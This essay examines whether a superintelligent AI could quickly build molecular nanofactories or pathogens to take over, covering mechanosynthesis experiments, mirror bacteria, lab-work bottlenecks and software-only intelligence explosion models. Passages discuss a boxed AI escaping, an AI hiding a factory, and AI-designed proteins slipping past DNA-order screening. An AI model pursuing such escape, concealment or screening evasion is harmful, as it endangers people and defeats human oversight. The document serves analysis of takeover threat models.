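In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a probe. His group has since come a little closer. Alonso Perez and colleagues built a compact cluster of three copper atoms by lowering atoms from a copper-coated tip, which they could not do by pushing atoms sideways. They also have tentative evidence of a four-atom cluster that is not flat. For them, reliably placing one atom after another was "the exception rather than the norm", though they note that another group has managed it over hundreds of attempts.

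The most relevant new results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with money from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Freitas and Merkle, describes the company's method, which reverses the microscope's usual arrangement. The researchers scatter tall molecules over a silicon surface and lower a silicon chip with an atomically flat end towards them. Each molecule acts as a tip that can image the chip and react with it, so the researchers know the structure on both sides.

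The molecule is a small diamond-like cage with a germanium atom at one corner. Three legs fix it to the surface, and it carries two carbon atoms capped with iodine. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe how they moved the carbon pair onto the chip. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's protective coating, which left two reactive silicon atoms. They then stripped the iodine from the molecule, turned off the voltage and brought the molecule and chip together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled back, the bond to germanium usually broke and the carbon stayed on the chip.

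They repeated this to draw an X out of nine carbon pairs, and added second pairs to existing ones to form four-carbon chains. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the method on bare silicon, where the same molecule left its carbon behind only about half the time and often tore out a silicon atom instead. Their next version, with shorter legs and carbon in place of germanium, removed a silicon atom at every attempt.

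| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom from coated silicon | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place one carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-carbon chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
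| Lengthen the other | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| The same | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

These results count against the strong form of Smalley's objection. Atoms do stick to the tool, but a chemist can change which bond breaks by altering the tool or preparing the surface. The results also show that it is hard to predict which bond will break. Cowie and colleagues calculated almost equal strengths for the two competing bonds, 5.200 electronvolts for germanium–carbon and 5.139 for silicon–carbon, but the germanium–carbon bond usually broke even though it was calculated to be slightly stronger.

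Yields are still far too low for a factory. If the four steps in Cowie and colleagues' sequence succeed independently, all four work about 70% of the time. A process with a 97% success rate at each step would complete a hundred steps without an error only about 5% of the time. Even a step that succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts could have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

The process is also slow, because the operators stop to take a new image after each approach. At one placement a minute, which is probably optimistic, a single microscope would need about 950 years to place a billion carbon atoms two at a time. The experiments also took place between −269 °C and −196 °C. At −269 °C, a tool of given stiffness strays only about a ninth as far as it does at room temperature, so success in these experiments does not guarantee that the method would work in a room-temperature factory.

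There are reasons to be cautious about the evidence itself. All three papers appeared as preprints. The company has filed patents on the work and does not publish the data behind the June 2026 results, though it will consider requests from academics. The researchers identify their products largely by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. Alonso Perez and colleagues recall that several groups, including their own, once saw lines in images that looked like hydrogen bonds, then learned that the bending of the probe could produce such lines where no bond existed. Cowie and colleagues do have other evidence, such as the change in the tool after each transfer, and they repeated each step dozens of times or more.

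This work is not diamond mechanosynthesis. The carbon is placed on silicon, chemists make the tools, and each tool deposits one pair of carbon atoms before the operator switches to an unused tool. Nobody has used this method to build a moving part or a tool that makes another tool.

### Sticking, heat and scarce elements

Some of titotal's objections concern the tips. Simulations suggested that two bare tips would fuse if they met, and that a tip would pull hydrogen atoms off its neighbours. The iodine cap partly answers these objections by keeping the tip inert until the operator needs it. Tips did pull off hydrogen in the laboratory, but in only nine of the 351 attempts that Cowie and colleagues report. A factory would have to cap and uncap millions of tips and dispose of the iodine each time.

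Critics with a background in chemistry and biology have raised broader objections, mostly to replicators operating outside controlled environments. One is that very small objects cannot stay much hotter than their surroundings, so a microscopic machine could not melt its raw material as a 3D printer does, or run a tiny furnace. But mechanosynthesis is meant to avoid melting by using mechanical force to overcome energy barriers, as the silicon experiments do.

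Scarce elements would limit some designs more than others. A shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, even though iron is one of the most common elements on Earth and they need very little of it. A replicator made mostly of metal would be limited much more, and its tiny parts would corrode quickly. Diamondoid designs mostly need carbon and hydrogen, which air, water and living things contain, so they would avoid this problem unless some essential part needed a rarer element.

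Energy supply limits how fast a solar-powered replicator could double but does not rule it out. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least as much energy as burning the diamond releases, about 33 megajoules per kilogram. A flat diamond replicator one thousandth of a millimetre thick, using 10% of the light in full sun, would need about 20 minutes to collect enough energy for the carbon in one copy. Averaged over day and night, it would need several times longer. Real machines would also lose energy in everything else they did.

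Energy also has to reach the moving parts. Cells use disposable fuel molecules, but a machine that did the same would need enzymes to make the fuel, which would bring it close to being a cell. Proponents reply that electricity or a turning shaft can carry power through a sealed wall. This is plausible for a factory connected to mains electricity, but less so for a machine the size of a bacterium.

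Surfaces cling together at the molecular scale, as Feynman warned. In a cell, water keeps the parts from clumping. Drexler's dry machines would instead hold each part on a bearing or a rail so that it never drifts into its neighbours. Keeping water and air out is probably harder, because a replicator has to take in material constantly and any stray molecule could ruin a tool tip. A factory could use large pumps and several airlocks, but nobody has shown how a free-floating machine could keep them out.

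Another objection is that useful catalysts have to flex. Enzymes change shape to grip a molecule, drive a reaction and let go, and the objection holds that a rigid tool could not do this or detect whether the reaction had happened. The CBN tools weaken the claim that flexing is necessary, since they drive reactions by motion and have no flexible pocket. They do not solve the detection problem, because the researchers check for a reaction by taking a picture, which would be much too slow for a factory.

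A self-replicating machine with a diamond shell may not have to divide, because a factory can build its copy outside itself and pass the parts through a door. It is unclear how such a machine could divide, since nobody knows how to take carbon atoms back out of diamond at low temperature.

Most of these objections are therefore stronger against the "diamondoid bacteria" of *AGI Ruin*, which would live on air and sunlight, than against a benchtop factory with mains power, bottled gas and a vacuum pump. But an AI would find such a factory much harder to hide than the bacteria.

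### Whether stronger bonds make a better replicator

Yudkowsky argues that such machines would be superior to biology largely because of their chemical bonds. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are usually strong. Folded proteins and cell membranes also depend on much weaker attractions, which he has compared to static cling. He argues that tiny machines with covalent bonds throughout could rip through cells and immune defences. He thinks evolution never produced them because it works through small mutations, which lead more easily to flimsy structures.

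In an online exchange, titotal objected that this misdescribes proteins. Covalent bonds hold a protein's long chain together, and the weaker forces hold the chain in its folded shape, so some proteins can unfold when heated and refold when cooled. Enzymes also need flexibility to work. But titotal agreed that a fully diamondoid machine, if anyone could make one, would be stronger and would survive conditions that ruin proteins. Yudkowsky replied that the detail about chains added nothing when explaining to the general public how such machines could kill.

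Yudkowsky is right that weak forces hold membranes together, but his claim about evolution needs more qualification. Many bacteria surround their membrane with a mesh of covalently bonded molecules, and the motor that drives a bacterium's tail turns freely, so natural selection can produce some covalent shells and rotating parts.

The larger difficulty is that strength has little to do with how well something spreads. Viruses are made of protein, genetic material and sometimes a fatty envelope, and they kill people every day. To replicate better than bacteria, a machine would have to copy itself faster, use food they cannot use, or survive in places they cannot. *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes when nutrients are plentiful, and a machine full of high-energy bonds might well be slower. Its advantage could lie in making things that cells cannot make, such as fast computers, which would matter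 more to an AI trying to replace its hardware than to one trying to kill people.

### How likely, and by what route

In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated about an 80% chance that a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle, while titotal put the chance between zero and 10%. titotal reasoned that every step has to work and that researchers had already found trouble with the earliest ones.

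Kokotajlo and titotal gave much closer estimates when the machine could be made of any material. Kokotajlo was 95% confident that some general-purpose nanofactory far more capable than ordinary life was possible. titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and "more impressive than bacteria and viruses" could exist, but had no idea how much more impressive. These claims are not quite the same, and both men described their figures as guesses.

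Kokotajlo, a fairly optimistic proponent, also guessed that there was a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory if a great many superintelligences worked on it, but only a 5% chance that it would be diamondoid, like the machines in the famous scenario. His reason for the lower figure was that an adequate material would probably be easier to develop than the best one. At the 2023 pace of progress, titotal expected no nanofactory for at least 60 years, if ever.

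Past forecasts give some reason to doubt confident dates. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and the Nanofactory Collaboration once planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. But the CBN results show that titotal was too quick to call the field "fairly dead". How much an AI could shorten the remaining work depends on how many experiments it would need.

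The early steps of the protein route are better established. Researchers can now design many proteins that do not occur in nature. They have folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. A British group made a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a cargo molecule, swings it across and releases it.

The difficulty lies in the last stage of Yudkowsky's scenario. titotal asked why a wobbly biological machine would hold a reactive tip better than a computer-controlled microscope does, and how it would stop the tips from sticking. One possible answer is that it would not try to build diamond at first. Soft machinery can produce hard materials, as diatoms do when they build silica shells, and it might build a series of increasingly stiff machines that eventually could make diamond. But diatoms do not place each atom at a chosen position.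 The process would also have to move out of water at some point, because water would destroy the bare tips that diamond mechanosynthesis requires. Nobody has demonstrated that transition, so the success of protein design makes the first stage of the scenario more believable but adds little support for the last.

### Altered organisms

A self-replicator can be dangerous without being made of diamond or leading to machines that are. The 1918 influenza virus killed tens of millions of people, and no law of nature prevents a worse pathogen. Whether an engineered organism could do more harm than natural ones is a question about biology, and the answer does not depend on whether any nanofactory design works.

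In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making mirror-image bacteria, warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, other animals and plants. Many biological molecules can take left- or right-handed forms, and living things use one form almost exclusively: left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. None exist.

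The scientists worried that immune systems, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, could fail to recognise or destroy mirror-image ones. Viruses and many other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack them. The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would take a large effort. They recommended that nobody make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

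The assessment is a forecast about an organism that nobody can test safely, and sceptics doubt that it would be as dangerous as the warning suggests. A mirror bacterium would be no more efficient than an ordinary one, and much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. The 38 scientists considered this shortage of food and concluded that it might not stop the organism from spreading. Unlike the case for diamondoid replicators, their case is based on a kind of machine that certainly works, and it concerns what would happen if that machine met few defences.

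An AI trying to kill people would therefore not need diamondoid if it could get such an organism made, though it would still need people or robots to maintain its computers.

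## Whether an AI could design such machines without years of laboratory work

Even if some kind of molecular factory is possible, estimates of how long it would take to develop differ widely. In Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario, an AI takes about a week to get from its first designed proteins to a self-replicator, while titotal expected human researchers to need at least 60 years. An AI would think much faster than those researchers and could shorten the design work enormously, but engineers developing a new kind of machine also have to test their designs, work out why they failed and try again. How much time an AI saved overall would depend on how many tests it needed and how many of them had to wait for earlier results.

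### How much an AI could infer from a little data

Yudkowsky makes his best-known argument that a superintelligence would need few experiments in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, people see distant stars brighten and dim, one star a second, in what looks like a code. After about seven weeks they have some four million bits, or half a megabyte, which encode a single picture from another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third. From these, physicists work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space and find equations for how the objects move. By the fifth picture, they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

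The people in the story represent an AI in a box, and the alien senders represent its slow-witted makers. The people eventually talk their way onto the aliens' internet and carry out a version of the 2006 scenario. This takes half a billion years for the people and three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even so, twenty perfectly informative bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million, so half a megabyte could in principle settle far more than any human would learn from it.

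But the bits have to bear on the question. Yudkowsky himself says that repetition adds nothing, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. In a 2023 reply, titotal showed how much this matters for the apple. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, that would move each of them about a billionth of a metre, while a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. On a webcam, the apples fall side by side with no visible attraction, which is, if anything, evidence that masses do not attract. Henry Cavendish detected the attraction in the 1790s only by building a very delicate balance with heavy lead balls and shielding it from draughts. titotal also disclosed that the apple and the grass pictured in the post were computer graphics, made with software that contained no law of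 gravitation.

The argument is good for apples but applies only partly to nanotechnology. As titotal concedes, no real AI would know so little. It could read every physics textbook, and physicists have had the basic equations for electrons and atoms since the 1920s. It would lack the narrower knowledge of how particular tips, surfaces and moving parts behave.

The story is also less extreme than its moral. Before the people design anything, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the alien experiments than the aliens had. They then use alien laboratories to make their molecules. Their designs therefore rely on experiments the aliens had already done, and the question for a real AI is whether humans have done the experiments it needs.

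### Thinking and testing

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thinking about it. His 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on his blog The Technium, repeats the week-long protein scenario almost step by step. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age from the existing literature, because it lacks the necessary data. He also argues that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepts that an AI could run simulations quickly, but says someone would have to check them against real cells, which grow at their own pace.

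Kelly is right that experiments set a minimum time, but his examples make it look longer than it needs to be. Ageing experiments are slow because animals age slowly, whereas a chemical bond forms or breaks in far less than a millionth of a second. Better equipment could speed up the slow parts of the mechanosynthesis experiments, such as taking images. Kelly expects an AI to accelerate science considerably and denies only that the results would be instant.

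A 2023 post, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, applies the objection to Yudkowsky's scenario. The post concedes that an experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every component. No catalogue of tested parts exists for molecular machines, so an AI would have to create one, which would take good laboratories and detailed reports of each failure. The AI could not easily hide this work inside an innocent project, because unrelated experiments would not yield the right data. The post concludes only that people who wanted to delay such machines could probably do so by years, even with a very capable AI running.

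Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same style of argument would have led someone in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding. People had told him this. He had considered protein folding the hardest step in his scenario, and had claimed only that an AI could solve special cases chosen because they were easy to predict. An AI far short of superintelligence later learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins in general.

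### What AlphaFold solved and what it left

A protein's folded shape largely determines what it can do. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes from amino-acid sequences with a typical error close to that of laboratory measurements. This was a success for Yudkowsky's side of the argument, since sceptics had treated predicting these shapes as a barrier.

The way DeepMind built AlphaFold supports the view that laboratory work is needed. DeepMind trained the program on roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out one at a time over about half a century, mostly with X-rays. AlphaFold also compares the sequences of related proteins, which reflect the results of a very long process of evolutionary trial and error. It spared biologists a great many new experiments by making better use of this existing data. Nobody has a comparable collection for mechanosynthesis,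 where researchers have so far achieved only hundreds of successful operations, using a few kinds of tool.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, whereas a designer starts with a job and needs a sequence that will do it. Progress in design has been fast too. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, a program that generates new proteins. When the researchers tested whether designs would stick to a chosen target, about 19% did. With BindCraft, published in 2025, the rate varied from 10% to 100% depending on the target and averaged about 46%. Earlier methods often required laboratories to screen thousands of candidates to find one that worked.

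Sticking to a target is one of the easier jobs to design for. The first machine in the 2006 scenario would also have to move a molecule and release it on command, and its new parts would have to fit together. Suppose it had ten parts and each design had a 46% chance of working. An AI that ordered one version of each part would get a complete working set about once in 2,400 attempts. If it ordered 20 versions of each, it would almost certainly have at least one good version of all ten, but somebody would have to test them to find out which ones worked. Good design tools can therefore replace years of screening with one round of tests, but that round is still necessary.

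Human scientists have had a partial solution to protein folding since 2020 and have not built an assembler. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's one-week forecast for a superintelligence, which is untested, but it means folding was not the last difficult step.

### Whether calculation could replace the missing experiments

If the data do not exist, an AI might calculate them. In principle, Schrödinger's equation describes how the electrons in a molecule behave and therefore which bonds will form. But each electron's behaviour depends on where all the others are, so storing the full solution for *N* electrons on a grid with ten points along each axis would take 10^(3*N*) numbers. Water, with ten electrons, would take 10^30 numbers. Benzene, with 42, would take 10^126, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

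Chemists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones take longer to compute. Density functional theory, the most common method, uses the overall density of electrons instead of the full solution, and its computing time grows roughly as the cube of the size of the system. For a more accurate method called coupled cluster, in the form that chemists often treat as a benchmark, computing time grows as the seventh power. The table assumes that both methods take one minute for ten atoms, although coupled cluster would actually take longer.

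| Atoms | Density functional theory | Coupled cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 20 | 8 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 17 hours | 19 years |
| 1,000 | 2 years | 190 million years |

Each entry is for one frozen arrangement of atoms. To follow a reaction, a computer has to recalculate the forces about once every femtosecond, so simulating a single microsecond takes about a billion calculations. With a computer a million times faster, a chemist could apply the cubic method to only 100 times as many atoms in the same time, and the seventh-power method to only about seven times as many.

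These exponents describe particular methods, not laws of nature. In 2013 chemists ran a coupled-cluster calculation on a whole small protein of 644 atoms by treating distant pairs of electrons more crudely than close ones. An AI might find many more such shortcuts. It could also simulate only the few dozen atoms around each reaction at this level, rather than a whole factory, and treat the finished parts as solid objects, much as circuit designers ignore individual electrons once they have a reliable transistor. Drexler's stiff parts suit this approach better than floppy proteins do.

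Accuracy is a harder problem, because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes a predicted rate by a factor of about 50, and errors of that size are common in density functional theory. If a designer calculated that an unwanted reaction needed an extra 0.9 electronvolts and the true figure were 0.6, the reaction would happen roughly 100,000 times as often as expected. Calculations with errors of 0.1 electronvolts also cannot predict which of two competing bonds will prevail when the difference between them is as small as in the CBN experiments.

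A careful designer could avoid reactions with closely matched possible outcomes and choose ones that strongly favor a single outcome, which is Yudkowsky's point about special cases. A superintelligence might find far more of these reactions than people have.

The designer still has to know how far to trust each calculation, and chemists normally learn that by comparing calculations with experiments on similar systems.

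Machine learning has made the calculations much faster. Researchers train a neural network on the results of many slow calculations, and the network estimates the forces in a new molecule in a fraction of the time. Meta and its academic partners released one training set in 2025, Open Molecules 2025, with more than 100 million density functional calculations. But a network trained on these inherits their errors, and it can be inaccurate for arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data. Bowen Deng and colleagues tested three widely used networks for materials and found that all three systematically underestimated energies and forces at surfaces, at defects and along the paths that atoms take as they move. The networks' training data consisted mostly of crystals near their resting state. A little extra training data corrected much of the error, but someone has to know the error is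 there before correcting it. These errors matter for mechanosynthesis because it consists almost entirely of surfaces, strained bonds and bare reactive tips.

### Whether chaos sets a lower ceiling

Some critics argue that no intelligence could make certain predictions, however good its methods. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) base this argument on chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny uncertainties exponentially. Their employer, the research group AI Impacts, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the bumper. Measuring the ball's initial position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

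Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* answered that good players do not need to predict all those bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. Fast, simple corrections can also replace long forecasts, as when a control system holds a turbulent plasma in place. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument would wrongly rule out human planning too, because humans also live among chaotic systems and still carry out plans.

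Chaos rules out some scenarios. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which a boxed AI makes one remark that changes someone's tone of voice, which leads step by step to nanofactories. No intelligence could plan that chain of events, though according to the page, few people's views depend on it. The argument is weaker against the machines themselves, because a designer would choose parts that sit in rails and bearings so that small disturbances die away.

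The pinball replies raise a problem for the one-week scenario, however. Control works by observing what happens and correcting it, so an AI that relies on control where it cannot predict needs instruments that send it measurements. Yudkowsky's first machine can receive instructions, perhaps as sound, but he does not explain how the AI would learn what the machine did in response.

Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that the behaviour of many systems cannot be worked out by any method much shorter than letting them run. He also thinks that such systems contain pockets of regularity, which make science possible. An engineer can try to design within those pockets, but nobody has mapped them for molecular machines.

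### What AI has done in real laboratories

AI systems can now choose experiments as well as analyse them. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein using the contents of cells instead of living cells. Over six rounds, the robots ran more than 36,000 reactions, and the cost of making the test protein fell by 40%. People still handled the reagents and supervised the work. The companies were also reporting on their own product.

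The robots ran an average of about 6,000 reactions in each of six rounds, so the AI could test many mixtures at once but had few chances to revise them. That suits a search for a better recipe, where nearly every mixture produces some protein and the AI can tell whether its recipes are improving. A half-built molecular machine may do nothing, and a failure with no obvious cause gives the AI much less information about what to change.

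Interpreting the results can also be a problem. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic materials it attempted in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none of the materials was new.

AI has also begun to design whole genomes. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using models trained on DNA to write genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 designs they assembled and tested, 16 worked, or about 6%. At that rate, a laboratory would need to test about 52 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. That rate is impressive because a genome of this kind has about a dozen genes that all have to work together. But the researchers started from a natural virus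 that biologists have studied for decades, and an AI designing the first assembler would have no working example.

An AI without robots would need people to do its laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested how much language models help with such work in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few people finishing, the trial is weak evidence about whether the models helped.

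The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so it is quite possible that AI gave a modest benefit or none. The models tested are now more than a year old, and a superintelligence might teach much better. The helper in Yudkowsky's scenario has an easier job, since he only mixes what arrives in the post. But if the mixture did not work, the AI would need him to find out why, and most of the novices in the trial struggled with far better-established procedures.

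### Two hundred rounds

Nobody knows how many rounds of experiments a first molecular factory would take. Suppose it takes 200, each depending on the result of the one before. A human team that needed two weeks to interpret each result and plan the next test, and three days to run it, would finish in a little over nine years. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 600 days, or about 20 months, to run the tests.

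If each test took three hours, the same AI would finish in 25 days. Faster equipment would save it another 19 months, on top of the nearly eight years saved by infinitely fast thought. In a week, it could complete 56 rounds at three hours each. An AI that relied on DNA sent by post could complete only two, because the fastest delivery that suppliers were advertising when Yudkowsky described his scenario took about three days.

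More laboratories would help less than faster ones. If each round had ten possible outcomes, an AI could prepare for all ten in advance, but covering the next two rounds would take 100 parallel experiments, and covering the next three would take 1,000. Better inference would help more. An AI that learned enough from each result to need only 20 rounds would take 60 days at three days a round, or two and a half days at three hours a round. *That Alien Message* is most persuasive on this point, because it gives a reason to think that human researchers learn much less from their experiments than they could.

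Yudkowsky could also reply that only the first few rounds depend on mail deliveries. Once a crude machine works, it could build and test its successors in the beaker, perhaps in seconds. If it could also send back its results, the later rounds might go very quickly. The slow part would then be getting the first machine to work, using ordinary biological laboratories and deliveries.

### The DNA order

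On this route, the AI has to buy DNA from a company, and many suppliers screen their orders. They compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and if they find a match, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that claims to represent about 80% of the world's capacity, have agreed to do this voluntarily since 2009.

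Screening of this kind is a better defence against an engineered disease than against a molecular machine. A protein that an AI had invented as a part for an assembler would resemble no known toxin, so the software would probably not flag it. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design programs could rewrite even known toxins so that some screening software missed them. After its suppliers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers tested this on computers and did not make the proteins.

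The law adds little so far. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required researchers with government funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. At the start of 2026, no federal law required American suppliers in general to screen. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early that year to make screening compulsory. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member states would have to approve. These measures focus on sequences related to known biological threats, so even if all of them became law, an order for an unfamiliar and apparently harmless protein would probably go through.

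## Self-improvement on the computers that already exist

An AI can work on its own software without moving a physical object. It can write a new training method, try it on the chips it already has and measure the result, with no need for a DNA supplier or a microscope. If it could improve far enough this way, Kruel's first premise, that fast self-improvement needs new hardware, would be false. The AI could then become superhuman before it built anything, as Yudkowsky's scenarios require.

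Researchers use the term "software-only intelligence explosion" for AI progress that accelerates through better software alone, while the stock of computers stays fixed. They usually count a model's training data and the tools programmers build around it as software. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI or run each copy faster. It also lets a developer train a more capable AI with the same amount of computing.

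*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Older technologies have similar loops, since better chips run better tools for designing chips, so a loop alone is little evidence of an intelligence explosion. Progress keeps accelerating only if each round comes faster than the one before.

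### Better researchers and harder problems

Economists model this as a contest between a growing workforce and a shrinking supply of easy ideas. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI research. Its growth rate is

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *E* × *S*^(−1/*r*)

where *E* is research effort, *k* is a constant and *r* measures the returns to research. The last factor shrinks as *S* grows, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The number *r* also has a concrete meaning: if the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times.

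While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AIs do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *E* is proportional to *S*, and the growth rate of *S* becomes proportional to *S*^(1−1/*r*). Each doubling of *S* then takes 2^(1/*r*−1) times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 2, a doubling of *S* doubles the workforce but makes further progress only about 1.41 times as hard. Software therefore grows about 1.41 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, the same doubling makes further progress four times as hard, so the next one takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

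| Total improvement | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| 8 times | 2.2 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 32 times | 2.8 months | 5 months | 31 months |
| 1,024 times | 3.3 months | 10 months | 85 years |

At *r* = 2, all the doublings, however many there are, fit within about 3.4 times the length of the first. Taken literally, the formula gives infinite efficiency in under four months, which is impossible, so it must fail before then. At *r* = 0.5, progress keeps slowing, but software still becomes eight times as efficient in seven months. A loop too weak to explode could therefore still change an AI substantially before it slowed down.

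### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can yet observe *r* for research done entirely by AIs, so economists estimate it from research done by people. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the loop could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. According to Forethought, the research organisation that published their report, they found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers grew.

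Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put *r* at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from computer vision, the field with the best data, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because the supply of computing for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because bigger hardware would no longer make new, easy improvements possible, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen as software approached its limits.

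These adjustments affect the estimate more than the data do. The estimate would fall below 1 without the allowance for more capable models, meaning the loop would die out, and would exceed 2 without the allowance for a fixed amount of hardware.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) contains a newer estimate, based on data on language models. The efficiency with which AI does a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07. The table compares this with estimates that Tadepalli collects from Ege Erdil and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Davidson and Houlden. The last column applies the simple formula above to each central estimate.

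| Basis of the estimate | *r* | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 115% |
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 96% |
| Computer vision with adjustments (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 89% |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 87% |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 72% |

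Only the last range is entirely above 1. Most of the central estimates imply acceleration, though much less than in the *r* = 2 case.

Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion, that AI must quickly take over new kinds of research task as well as become more efficient at the tasks it can already do. In most models, enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. People have to do any tasks that AI can't, and their pace eventually limits the rest of the research. Efficiency matters too, because the same chips have to cover more work as AI takes over more tasks.

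Tadepalli measured how quickly AI takes over tasks using the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which an AI succeeds 50% of the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. On that estimate, AI is taking over tasks fast enough for an intelligence explosion, with returns of 3.45 compared with the 1 required. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, while choosing a research direction may be hard for reasons other than how long it takes.

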